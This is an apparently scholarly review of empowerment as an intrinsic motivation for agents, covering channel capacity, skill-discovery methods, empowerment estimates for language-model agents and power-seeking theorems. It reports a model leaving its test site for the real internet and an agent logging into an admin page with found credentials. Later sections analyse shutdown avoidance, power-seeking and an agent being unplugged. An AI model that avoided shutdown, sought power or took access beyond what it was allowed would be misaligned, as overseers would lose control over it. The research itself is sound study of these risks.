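The best division of the budget gives channel i power pᵢ = w − N/gᵢ², or zero where that would be negative. (Tiomkin and colleagues print the gains without the squares, but power grows with the square of the gain.) Engineers call this water-filling because it is like pouring an amount of water P into a vessel whose floor has height N/gᵢ² in channel i. The water settles at level w, and its depth above each part of the floor is the power for that channel.

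Suppose two channels have floors at heights 1 and 4. With a budget of 2, the water rises to level 3 and doesn't reach the second channel, so the capacity is ½ log₂ 3, or 0.79 bits. With a budget of 5, the water rises to level 5, so the channels receive 4 and 1, and the capacity is 1.32 bits. An equal split would give 1.25 bits. An agent with a small budget is therefore scored only on what it can influence most easily.

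This explains why the upright position scores highest, but it doesn't prove that a greedy agent will get there. Tiomkin and colleagues note that such an agent climbs to a local maximum of the score. Jung and colleagues leave open which systems have scores that rise towards the best states from far away. The pendulum Salge and colleagues describe did not always end upright.

The explanation also depends on where the noise enters. If gusts of wind with variance W push the pendulum in the same way as the motor, gravity at the top amplifies the gusts along with the agent's push, and the signal-to-noise ratio becomes g²P/(g²W + N). When the sensor noise N is very small, the gain g cancels out and the top loses its advantage. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) treats the two kinds of noise separately, using an underpowered pendulum as its example.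 Jung and colleagues added the same noise to every predicted outcome, whatever the state, and this kind of noise favours the top.

### How noise and units change the ranking

The capacity formula depends only on the ratio of signal to noise. Suppose an agent can go to state A, where it controls its position (in metres) with a signal power of 15, or to state B, where it controls a temperature (in degrees) with a signal power of 3. The table gives each state's score in bits under four assumptions about the noise.

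| Position noise (variance) | Temperature noise (variance) | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 8.6 | 4.1 |
| 0 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

The agent has the same physical powers in every row, but it goes to A in the first row, B in the second and A in the third. In the last row it has no basis for choosing.

Changing units matters only when the designer enters a standard noise variance, such as 1, instead of converting the noise along with the signal. The third row shows the position noise that results from a variance of 1 when the program measures position in centimetres instead of metres. Jung and colleagues set the noise variance to 0.01 for both the pendulum's angle in radians and its angular velocity in radians per second. For the angle, this is a blur of about 6 degrees. If they had measured angles in degrees and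 kept the same number, the blur would have been 0.1 degrees.

Without noise, their agent's empowerment would still have been finite, because it had only 125 action sequences to choose from. But every state in which those sequences led to 125 different outcomes would have scored log₂ 125, or 6.97 bits, so the agent could not have ranked those states. Too much noise also removes the differences between states, because the outcomes blur together. As with the horizon in the maze, the score is informative only at intermediate values. Jung and colleagues say they found suitable noise levels for each system by trial and error and chose the shortest horizon that achieved "the desired effect", so they already knew what behaviour they wanted when they tuned the score.

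Real sensors have a definite resolution, and that resolution determines how much noise to assume. Jung and colleagues make a similar argument when they describe the added noise as a model of limited precision and a natural assumption for a physical robot. If a thermometer's noise variance is 1, then 1 is the right number, whatever units the programmer prefers. This settles the ranking for a given robot with given sensors.

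The ranking of states A and B depends on the robot's equipment. B overtakes A when the variance of the temperature noise falls below 0.2, so a technician could change where the robot goes by fitting a better thermometer. The robot may be able to get the same result by averaging readings from the thermometer it has. If the errors are independent and the temperature stays constant, averaging six readings divides the variance by six, and B then scores 2.1 bits against 2.0 for A. The ranking therefore also depends on how long the robot spends measuring, which it partly controls. An agent that could improve its own instruments could also raise its score without gaining more power over the world.

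The reply also works only when the output is a sensor reading. If the output is the predicted state of the world, as Cannell proposes, the state variables have no built-in resolution, so the designer has to choose one.

### What feedback changes

The pendulum agent observes the pendulum and chooses a torque every 0.2 seconds, so its behaviour is closed loop. But it scores each state by what it could achieve with three torques fixed in advance, which is an open-loop measure. The score can therefore understate what the agent could do by reacting.

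Suppose a coin toss decides which of two doors is unlocked, and the agent sees the result. It can try one door, and if it gets through, it can set three lamps to any of eight patterns. An agent that must choose all its actions before seeing the coin will pick the wrong door half the time, and its capacity is 2.5 bits if the output is everything it observes. An agent that can react to the coin can always get in, or stay out on purpose, so it has nine outcomes to choose from, or 3.17 bits.

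Feedback also makes ordinary mutual information misleading. Imagine an agent that watches ten coin tosses and copies each one a step later. Its actions and its observations share nine bits of information, yet it has no influence on the coins. Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, removes this error by counting only what flows forward from actions to observations:

I(Aⁿ → Oⁿ) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁), summing over i from 1 to n

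Each term is the number of bits that the actions so far reveal about the next observation to someone who already knows the earlier observations. For the copying agent, every term is zero. Massey and Peter Massey later proved a conservation law that accounts for the nine bits. The mutual information between the two sequences equals the directed information from actions to observations plus the directed information from observations to actions. In his 2011 doctoral thesis, Philippe Capdepuy defined a closed-loop version of empowerment as the largest value of the directed information I(Aⁿ → Oⁿ) over all the ways an agent could react to what it sees.

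Tiomkin and colleagues' generalised empowerment lets the agent act for some steps and then wait, and measures its influence over a whole stretch of later states instead of only the last. The agent still draws its action sequence at the start, so the score covers a richer output but remains open-loop. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani followed this in 2025 with *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* cites that work for the idea that such motivations can help an agent withstand random or hostile disturbances that would defeat a strategy built for one task. An open-loop score is compatible with such robustness as long as the agent keeps observing its state and choosing again, as the pendulum agent does.

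### Influence and responsiveness

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, generalise Capdepuy's definition so that the actions and the observations can come from different periods. One can then measure, for example, how much an agent's actions in the morning influence what it observes in the evening. For actions from step a to step b and observations from step c to step d, they maximise the following sum over the permitted agents:

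Σ I(A_a…A_min(b,i) ; O_i | A₁…A_(a−1), O₁…O_(i−1)), summing over i from max(a,c) to d

The terms after the bar remove the effect of earlier events. Without them, an action before the morning that affected both periods would look like one period influencing the other.

Abel and colleagues state that their definition reduces to the original one when the agent must commit to its actions in advance. This holds for the version whose output is the whole series of observations, but it can fail when only the last observation counts. Suppose a lamp comes on or stays off at random, and the agent can then toggle it or leave it alone. An agent that must decide in advance cannot influence whether the lamp ends up on, so its empowerment is 0 bits over the last observation but 1 bit over the whole series, which shows whether the lamp changed.

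Abel and colleagues use "plasticity" for the same quantity with the roles reversed, the amount by which an agent's observations influence its actions. An agent's plasticity is its environment's influence on it. If Alice and Bob play poker, Bob's responsiveness to Alice's moves equals Alice's influence on Bob.

Their main theorem limits the sum of the two. Take one particular agent in one environment, a window of actions and a window of observations. The influence of the actions on the observations plus the influence of the observations on the actions cannot exceed the smaller of two numbers:

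- the number of actions in the window × log₂ (the number of possible actions)
- the number of observations in the window × log₂ (the number of possible observations)

The proof extends the conservation law to arbitrary windows. The agent's influence on its observations and their influence on its actions add up to the mutual information between the windows, given the past, and two sequences cannot share more information than either contains. With ten steps, two possible actions and two possible observations, the limit is 10 bits. An agent that sets a lamp at random at every step uses all 10 bits to influence the lamp, and its observations have no effect on its actions. The printed bound gives the window lengths as b − a and d − c, which is one step too short because both endpoints count. Taken literally, it would imply that a single flick of a switch could not control a lamp.

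Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the first room the lever does nothing and the light changes at random. The lever's control over the light increases from room to room until it is complete in the last. The mouse can learn most in the first room, where it has no control. It has plasticity only if it acts on what it sees, so a mouse that ignored the light would have none in any room.

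The measure also has the odd consequence, which Abel and colleagues acknowledge, that every agent in a deterministic environment has zero plasticity. A controller that balances a pendulum in a noiseless simulator constantly checks and corrects the angle, but its past actions already determine everything it observes.

The theorem concerns the information that one agent's behaviour actually sends. Empowerment is a capacity, so the theorem does not limit the sum of empowerment and plasticity. Suppose the first of an agent's ten actions switches a lamp to automatic or manual. On automatic, the lamp flickers at random, while on manual, each of the other nine actions turns it on or off. An agent that chooses automatic and copies each flicker one step late has 8 bits of plasticity and no actual influence. Its capacity is still at least 9 bits, because it could have chosen manual. The total is therefore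 at least 17 bits, which does not contradict the theorem.

The trade-off therefore has different effects on the two kinds of agent that Leibfried and colleagues distinguish. An agent that seeks high-capacity states can remain fully responsive once it reaches them. An agent rewarded for the information its own behaviour sends gains by responding less to what it observes whenever it is at the limit. If it reached the maximum, it would not respond to its observations at all.

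## Learned skills: the lower bound that trained agents maximise

An agent that sees the world through a camera cannot compute its empowerment exactly. Researchers still use the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, for example in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), but it has to handle many states as well as many action sequences. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the computation also grows with the square of the number of states. A black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states, more than 10¹²⁰. Researchers who train larger agents therefore maximise a lower bound on mutual information, which a neural network can estimate from experience.

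### Guessing the action from its result

Mutual information is symmetric, so one can also calculate it from the side of the actions:

I(A;S′|s) = H(A|s) − H(A|S′,s)

Kiefer reads this form as requiring actions to be varied but reliably related to what follows. The first term is easy to compute because the agent chooses how to draw its actions. The second term is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the result is known, −E[log₂ p(a|s′,s)], where E is an average over actions and the states that result. Nobody knows p(a|s′,s), the true probability that action a led from s to s′, in a complicated world.

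David Barber and Felix Agakov put a guess in its place. A decoder, usually a neural network, looks at the start and the result and gives each action a probability q(a|s′,s). The average log-probability then drops by

E[log₂ p(a|s′,s)] − E[log₂ q(a|s′,s)] = E[KL(p‖q)]

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence on the right measures how far q is from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. So

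I(A;S′|s) ≥ H(A|s) + E[log₂ q(a|s′,s)]

The right-hand side is a variational lower bound, and it falls short of the mutual information by exactly the decoder's error.

Suppose the lamp matches its switch nine times in ten and the person picks both settings equally often. If the decoder assigns the matching setting a probability of 0.9, the bound is 0.53 bits, which is the true mutual information. If it assigns 0.6, the bound is 0.20 bits. If it assigns 0.9999, the bound is −0.33 bits, although mutual information is never negative. The person has the same influence in all three cases. An agent that maximises the bound can therefore raise it by having more influence or by acting where the results are easier for its decoder to interpret.

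Mohamed and Rezende's agent learned from images alone. It tried action sequences and recorded the images before and after each one. The decoder learned to reconstruct the sequence from the two images, one action at a time. A second network learned to favour sequences the decoder could reconstruct, and to estimate the empowerment of any image in a single pass. The method needs no model of the world because the agent gets its samples by acting.

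In rooms with at most 400 states, the researchers could check the estimates against exact values. In a two-room world the correlation was 1.00 and R² was 0.90, which suggests that the estimates ranked the cells almost perfectly but were somewhat off in size. They then used the estimates in worlds too large for exact calculation, with a greedy agent and a horizon of five steps. The agent built walls to hold back lava and fled from a predator. With a locked door between two rooms, the estimates were highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and near the door afterwards.

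Mohamed and Rezende argue that the designer of an agent that observes pixels doesn't have to choose what to count, since the agent takes account of every object it sees. But the designer still chooses the camera and where it points, and that choice matters as much as the choice of sensor did in the grid worlds.

### Skills instead of sequences

This agent still scored states by open-loop sequences. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) describes a grid world where this is a serious handicap. A narrow corridor opens into a square with a chessboard pattern. Only "left" and "right" are safe on half of the square's cells, and only "up" and "down" on the other half. Any other action sends the agent to a corner where it is stuck for a long time. Safe moves sometimes fail, so an agent that commits to a sequence soon loses track of which kind of cell it is on. Its open-loop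 empowerment in the square is low and falls as the sequence gets longer, so it prefers the corridor. An agent that observes its cell before each move can cross the square safely.

The researchers therefore replaced the sequence with a skill (they say "option"), a policy π(a|s,z) that reacts to each state and takes a label z as an extra input. Training goes round a loop:

1. Draw a label z from a distribution p(z), for example one of sixteen labels.
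2. Let the agent act on that label for an episode.
3. Train a decoder q(z|s) to guess the label from the state or states that the agent reached.
4. Reward the agent with log₂ q(z|s) − log₂ p(z).
5. Adjust the policy to earn more reward, and start again.

With sixteen equally likely labels, the second part of the reward is 4 bits. The agent's total reward is 4 bits if the decoder gives the right label a probability of 1, 3 bits if it gives that label a probability of one half, and zero if it gives all sixteen labels the same probability. The average reward is the variational bound again, with labels in place of actions.

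Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC) rewards the agent only for where it ends up. In a noisy grid world with 30 labels, the agent learned to go to a different area for each label. The score covers only what the agent has learned to do, which answers Cannell's objection about the cryptocurrency. Gregor and colleagues add that an agent seeking empowerment should go where it expects to have the most control after learning, rather than where it has the most now.

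VIC can also learn p(z), as the definition of capacity requires, so that it draws successful labels more often. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues found in *Diversity is All You Need* (2018) that this worked badly. VIC drew labels that already had distinctive skills more often, so those skills got more practice and the other labels fell out of use. On a simulated running robot, VIC soon drew only a handful of skills. If only four of sixteen labels remain in use, the score cannot exceed 2 bits.

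Their own method, DIAYN, keeps p(z) uniform. It also rewards the agent at every state, not just the last, and makes each skill act as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable. The two methods differ less over p(z) than it seems, because the VIC paper also suggested a fixed distribution and used one in its experiments, as *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018) points out. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) objects that a fixed distribution doesn't depend on the state, so an agent in a dead end draws from the same list of skills as an agent at a crossroads.

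### What the optimum requires

To score 4 bits with sixteen labels, an agent needs to draw the labels equally often and reach states that identify each one with certainty. The score is the same whether the sixteen skills end a centimetre apart, end a kilometre apart, or are poses the agent strikes without going anywhere, provided the decoder can tell them apart. Swapping labels between skills doesn't change the score either. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that this symmetry is harmless here, though it would not be if the labels stood for a person's goals.

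Only noise sets a minimum distance, because the decoder must be able to tell the endpoints apart. DIAYN's reward for every state may favour short trips, because an agent that takes up its pose immediately earns nearly 4 bits per step from then on, while an agent on a long walk may pass through places that other skills also use. Skills can still share a route, however. In a test with a hallway leading to a large room, DIAYN's skills left the hallway together and spread out in the room, because the later rewards made up for the early ones they missed.

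For grid worlds, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that their full objective has a unique optimum, in which the skills divide the cells evenly and each skill visits its own cells equally often. With 64 cells and sixteen skills, each skill would cover four cells. This defines an end state for each skill, but the objective does not determine which skill the agent should follow after training.

"Diversity Is All You Need" acknowledges that a slight difference in states is enough to distinguish two skills, so it also rewards random actions to push the skills apart. A skill that acts randomly near the states another skill visits will sometimes enter them, and the decoder will misidentify it. How far the skills spread therefore partly depends on the weight given to randomness, which was set to 0.1 after some trials.

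In training, a simulated half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and walk in curves, but none of its skills made it walk in a straight line. Some skills solved standard control tasks even though the agent had never received the reward for them. These results came from particular bodies and training settings, and the formula alone does not imply them. Training can also discourage an agent from visiting new states. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* explains that the decoder has not yet learned to connect a new state with any label, so the agent loses reward for going there.

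### Skills that the objective leaves out

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such a list of skills could contain a good policy for every later task. They describe a policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps weighted less. The distributions that policies can achieve form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. For any reward that depends only on the state, at least one best policy lies at a corner, and every corner is best for some reward. A complete list would therefore need a skill at every corner.

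Suppose the algorithm can choose how often to draw each possible policy. The mutual information is then the average KL divergence between each skill's distribution and the average over all skills. To maximise it, the algorithm gives probability only to the policies furthest from the average. These lie at corners, so every learned skill is optimal for some task.

But the list contains at most as many distinct skills as there are states, except in special cases where extra corners are equally far from the average. The polytope can have as many corners as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With ten states and four actions, that means at most 10 skills for up to 1,048,576 corners. Adding labels beyond that limit only produces duplicate skills.

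The objective can discard a useful skill. In a small example, an agent can slide down one of three chutes and must then stay in the room where it lands.

| Chute | Red room | Blue room | Green room |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Third | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The mutual information is highest, at about 0.45 bits, when the agent uses the first two chutes equally often and never uses the third. If someone later offers a reward for being in the green room, the third chute is twice as good as either of the others, but the agent has no skill that uses it.

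Eysenbach and colleagues also prove a result in favour of these methods. If an adversary picks the reward after training, and the agent is penalised both for the reward it misses and for each bit of KL divergence between its starting distribution over states and the one it adopts, then the best starting distribution is the average over the learned skills. The proof assumes an idealised learner that can adjust its distribution over states directly, whereas a real agent has to adjust the weights of a network and explore to find out what changes. Under that assumption, the theorem supports skill discovery as preparation for a task that somebody else will set. The counting result is still an argument against picking a finished skill from the list.

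### Adding distance

KL divergence does not depend on the distance between states. Stretching every position by a factor of 100,000, so that centimetres become kilometres, leaves the mutual information unchanged. In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) attribute the simple, static skills that earlier methods often found to this property. They replace the KL divergence with a Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another.

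In practice, METRA learns a map φ that turns each state into a point in a small space. Two states that are one time step apart must lie at most one unit apart on the map. A skill z is a direction in this space, and the agent's reward for moving from s to s′ is its progress in that direction:

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

Over an episode, these rewards add up to z · (φ(final state) − φ(first state)). If z has length 1, this total cannot exceed the number of steps the agent needs to get between the two states. A robot that moves one centimetre per step can earn at most 1 for ending a centimetre from its start and 100,000 for ending a kilometre away.

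Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods, including DIAYN, on five simulated robot tasks. Only METRA learned varied ways for a four-legged robot and a humanoid to move around using camera images. The methods based on mutual information left large areas unexplored, even one with an added exploration bonus. The experimenters coloured the floors in those two camera-based tasks so that a robot could work out its position from the image.

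For this repair, the designer must choose a measure of distance and a space of skills. An earlier method used straight-line distance between state descriptions, which worked when the description was a list of positions and joint angles but failed on pixels. METRA measures distance in time steps, which do not depend on how the designer describes the state. The skill space determines how much the map can keep. Park and colleagues gave the ant and the humanoid two dimensions, the four-legged robot four, and a kitchen robot 24 separate labels. With two dimensions, the map favours whatever takes longest to traverse, which for a robot on an open floor is its location rather than the pose of its legs.

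However, travel time does not measure importance. Park and colleagues acknowledge that distances in their map are symmetric, so if a journey takes longer in one direction, the shorter time limits the distance. Suppose a robot can break a vase in one step and never mend it. The states with the vase whole and broken are at most one unit apart, so the damage hardly affects the objective. Park and colleagues suggest an asymmetric distance as a remedy but did not test it.

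### Measuring language-model agents

Recent work also uses these estimates to measure agents trained for other purposes. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) seeks a measure of general ability that needs no list of tasks. Its "effective empowerment" is the mutual information between an agent's next action and a randomly chosen later state, averaged over the states the agent visits. Because this uses the agent's ordinary policy, it is not a capacity, and an agent that always took the same action in a given state would score zero, however able it was. In the experiments, varied goals help to produce varied actions.

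The EELMA method turns text into vectors, so that two descriptions of the same situation count as nearly the same state. It learns to pick out the true later observation from a set of candidates, once knowing the action and once without knowing it. The difference between the two scores estimates what the action adds. Each score comes from a lower bound, but the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound, and some estimates are negative.

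In text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the values can be calculated directly, their rank correlation with the estimates was between 0.80 and 0.94. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason before acting, task performance fell, and so did the estimate, from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle.

They then tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks on copies of real sites. Within three of the four sites, the estimate had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with discounted reward, which gives less credit for slow successes. On the shopping site there was no relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, though simpler measures such as the variety of pages visited did worse.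 The results for three of the models on the Reddit copy show how far the estimate can diverge from success:

| Model | Tasks solved | Discounted reward | Estimate in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 of 106 | 0.015 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 106 | 0.054 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 18 of 105 | 0.032 | 0.39 |

The model that solved the most tasks had the lowest estimate. The fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, performed poorly, but its estimate was about as high as those of GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 40 per cent of its attempts, it left the test site for the real internet, where it could reach many pages irrelevant to the task.

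On τ-bench, a customer-service test, Song and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen2.5. In the airline tasks, the estimate rose with model size from 0.59 to 0.74 bits, as did the reward. In the retail tasks, where the models passed only 3 to 7 per cent of the time, the estimate fell with size. The smaller models invented invalid commands and got back varied error messages, which carried plenty of information about what they had typed. This is close to Cannell's echo command, but it arose without any training to maximise the estimate.

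The theory behind the measure helps to explain these failures. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem that effective empowerment sets a lower limit on average reward, but the theorem assumes, among other things, that rewards are spread uniformly over all states. A real task rewards only a few states, so influence over the others may bring no reward.

The paper's last experiment tests whether the estimate can flag an agent that is gaining more access than it should. GPT-4o had to find a hidden username and password and log in to a shop's administration page, which it did in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid credentials scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames. The estimate was computed without any indication that logging in mattered, which makes it attractive for monitoring. But the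 retail results suggest that an alarm based on this score could also go off for a weak model that is only collecting error messages.

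## A capable agent that maximises its own empowerment

Logging in to an administration page increases what an agent can do, so an agent that maximised its own empowerment would have a reason to log in wherever it could. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell applies this reasoning to a system with a superhuman model of the world. He argues that it would seek knowledge, wealth, health, immortality, status and influence, and describes it as an AI that "does not love or hate us, but simply does not care". The list fits the intuition behind empowerment, but only part of it follows from the formula. Other parts depend on the horizon, the outputs and the rule for choosing actions, and the rest is supported only by argument.

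### An option that the agent never uses

Suppose an agent holds a token that it can exchange once for any of eight goods. Within one step it can bring about nine outcomes, because it can also keep the token, so its empowerment is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. After the exchange, its actions have no effect, so its empowerment is 0. A greedy agent compares 3.17 with 0 and keeps the token. It faces the same comparison at every later step, so it never makes the exchange. An agent that maximises the discounted sum of its empowerment over time does the same, whatever the discount factor, because only the steps when it holds the token add to the sum.

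The score of 3.17 bits comes entirely from purchases the agent could make but never does. The score is calculated from a distribution over actions, which *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) calls the "source". This distribution gives spending the token a probability of 8/9, but the agent acts on a different policy, which never spends it.

A longer horizon doesn't help. The table gives the score in bits for some variants of the example. In the last two, one of the goods is a kit that can set five lamps to any pattern in one step.

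| Variant | With the token | After the best purchase | What a greedy agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, only the last state counts | 3.17 | 0 | Keeps the token |
| Ten steps, the whole history counts | 6.34 | 0 | Keeps the token |
| Lamp kit, one step | 3.17 | 5.00 | Buys the kit |
| Lamp kit, two steps | 5.32 | 5.00 | Keeps the token |

With a one-step horizon, the agent buys the kit because the lamp patterns don't count among its options until it owns the kit. With a two-step horizon, it already counts all 32 patterns before buying, along with the seven other goods and the token, so buying the kit would reduce its options. A longer horizon makes the agent less willing to spend here, for the same reason that a far-sighted agent in a maze avoids one-way moves.

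The rule the agent uses to choose its actions matters more. An agent rewarded for the information its own behaviour sends must spend the token to earn any reward. If it ignores future reward, it spends the token at the first step with probability 8/9. With a discount factor of 0.9, its best policy is to spend the token with probability 0.28 at each step, so it waits about three and a half steps on average and then buys something at random. A task reward can also end the hoarding. If one of the goods gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and the agent adds its empowerment to that reward with weight β, it buys the good when β is below about 0.32 and otherwise keeps the token.

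If the token has an expiry time, a greedy agent with a one-step horizon holds it until the last moment. Every action then leads to a score of 0, so the tie-breaking rule determines whether the agent buys something or lets the token expire.

### Agents that want something else

Most discussion of power-seeking AI concerns agents with ordinary goals, for which power is only a means. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave this idea a formal treatment. They define the power of a state as the average success an agent could have from there over many possible goals. A goal is a reward function R, which assigns a reward to each state, and V*(s) is the largest discounted total of rewards that an agent starting in s can expect. For a distribution of reward functions and a discount factor γ,

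POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The subtraction removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent does not control. The fraction in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

In the token example, suppose that each of the nine outcomes has an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent with the token can choose the best of the nine, which is worth 0.9 on average. After a purchase it has only one outcome, worth 0.5 on average. So POWER is also higher with the token than after any purchase. But an agent that pursues one of these reward functions spends the token immediately unless keeping it has the highest reward, which happens one time in nine. This agent values options only until it knows how to use them, whereas an agent that maximises empowerment goes on valuing them indefinitely.

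The main theorem concerns agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. For example, an agent might have to choose between shutdown and entering a room with three places where it could stay for ever. Any four different rewards can be assigned to these four final states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter of them, so entering the room is optimal in the other three quarters.

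More generally, one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another if swapping pairs of states turns the second set into part of the first. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any reward function, at least as many ways of shuffling its rewards among states favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. This is what they mean by "most reward functions". It follows that agents that maximise reward tend to avoid shutdown when shutdown is a state with no exit and other lasting states are available. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run outcomes open.

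The proofs require a finite number of states, an agent that observes the full state, and an optimal policy. They do not show that optimal agents always head for the state with the most POWER. In one counterexample, one action gives access to three final states and has a POWER of 3/4, while another leads more directly to two of those states and has a POWER of 2/3. When rewards are random, the second action is optimal two-thirds of the time. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and state that their results do not prove that a superintelligent system would seek power.

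Later work relaxed some of these conditions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) does not require optimal behaviour, only that changing some parameter, such as a utility function, can redirect the decision procedure from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers what training leaves undetermined. It starts with a reward function under which the trained agent would accept shutdown in a new situation, then swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could visit repeatedly. The new function agrees with every reward the agent received in training, but the agent now avoids shutdown if it values the future highly enough.

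In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that designers do not choose reward functions by shuffling, so a count of shufflings is weak evidence about the systems they will build. The result on trained agents partly answers this, because even a carefully chosen reward may not determine how an agent behaves outside training. Thorstad also points out that a system may learn to pursue something other than the reward it received in training. His main objection is that the theorems establish a tendency to keep options open, which is much weaker than a tendency to disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that in many situations no option gives an agent more power than the others in any relevant sense, so the tendency does not help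 predict what the agent will do. According to the paper, predictions should be better where an agent could gain near-absolute power.

These objections mostly concern whether ordinary goals lead an agent to seek power, but an agent built to maximise its own empowerment seeks power directly. It has no competing goal that would stop it from robbing the bank. Its empowerment score also ranks any two states, although the ranking can change with the horizon, the outputs and the noise.

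### Where POWER and capacity disagree

Turner and colleagues prefer POWER to empowerment partly because the original n-step definition of empowerment gives odd results. For example, if an agent leaves a depot for either of two towns and must return at the next step, its empowerment at the depot is 1 bit for every odd horizon and 0 for every even one. Empowerment therefore doesn't converge as the horizon grows, whereas POWER converges as the discount factor approaches 1.

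In another of their examples, an agent chooses soup or salad and then watches one of two films. In one world the choice of lunch determines the film, and in another the agent chooses each separately. Both worlds have two possible outcomes after one step and two after two, so their n-step empowerment is the same. But POWER is higher for most reward functions when the choices are separate, because the agent can then have both its favourite lunch and its favourite film. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that counting whole trajectories could fix the problem. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version of empowerment that counts them, which gives 1 bit when lunch determines the film and 2 bits when it does not.

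The two measures can still rank states differently when outcomes are uncertain. In room A, a switch reliably selects one of two final outcomes. In room B, a dial selects one of three, but one time in five it produces one of the three at random. Room A has the higher capacity, at 1 bit compared with 0.89 bits. If each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, room B has the higher POWER, at 0.70 compared with 0.67. An agent that wants a good result would therefore choose room B, accepting some unreliability in exchange for a third possible outcome, while an agent that wants control would choose room A.

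POWER also levels off as options are added, while empowerment keeps growing. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER cannot exceed the average value of the highest reward in the world. If the token could buy any of 800 goods instead of eight, its POWER would rise from 0.90 to 0.999, leaving almost nothing to gain from further options. Its empowerment would rise from 3.17 to 9.65 bits, and each further doubling of the number of goods would add about one more bit.

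### Does every ideal agent maximise empowerment?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, make a much broader claim about AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, weighs each by how well it fits past experience, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed a variant, Self-AIXI, that replaces AIXI's exhaustive search with predictions of its own behaviour. It makes these predictions using ζ, a weighted mixture of candidate policies. Hayashi and Takahashi argue that ζ approaches the optimal policy π* as the agent learns.

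They start from the variational bound used to train agents, which equals the true mutual information minus the decoder's error. They then put π* in the place of the true distribution over actions and ζ in the place of the decoder's guess:

variational empowerment = I(actions; later history) − expected sum of KL(π*‖ζ)

If ζ converges to π*, the KL term disappears. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the ideal agent maximises empowerment and that power-seeking can therefore arise as a motive in itself, as well as a means to reward.

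The conclusion does not follow, because when the error disappears, the bound equals the information that the agent's actions carry, and nothing makes that information large. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each step that it keeps a lamp off. Its optimal policy always selects "off", so its actions carry no information. Once ζ matches this policy, the KL term and the mutual information are both zero, although the agent's empowerment is 1 bit. The mutual information was 1 bit earlier, when the agent was still choosing between the two settings at random.

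The substitution itself is also doubtful. A decoder infers an action from its result, whereas a policy selects the next action based on the past. ζ could predict every action perfectly even if none of them affected the world.

The convergence result, from earlier work on Self-AIXI, is that the agent's expected reward approaches the best possible if the true environment is among those the agent considers. Two policies can earn the same reward and still differ, so proving that the KL term vanishes requires a further assumption.

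The paper's account of power-seeking is interpretation. Hayashi and Takahashi imagine a choice between two regions that offer the same short-term reward, one of which gives the agent more control. They write that an agent driven purely by reward might be indifferent, while one that seeks empowerment prefers control. That preference follows if the agent has a bonus for empowerment, but AIXI has no such bonus. If AIXI chooses the region with more control, it is because it expects more reward there later, which is the instrumental explanation Turner and colleagues had already formalised. The paper contains no experiments and assumes unlimited computing power and memory.

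### The agent as part of the world

The channel model puts the agent outside the world, as a box that can always send in any action. Cannell notes that a real machine is a physical object, and that someone could unplug the wire that carries its output. What the formula then gives depends on how the designer describes the machine:

- If the model leaves out the wire, the agent expects to keep its normal control and does nothing to protect the connection.
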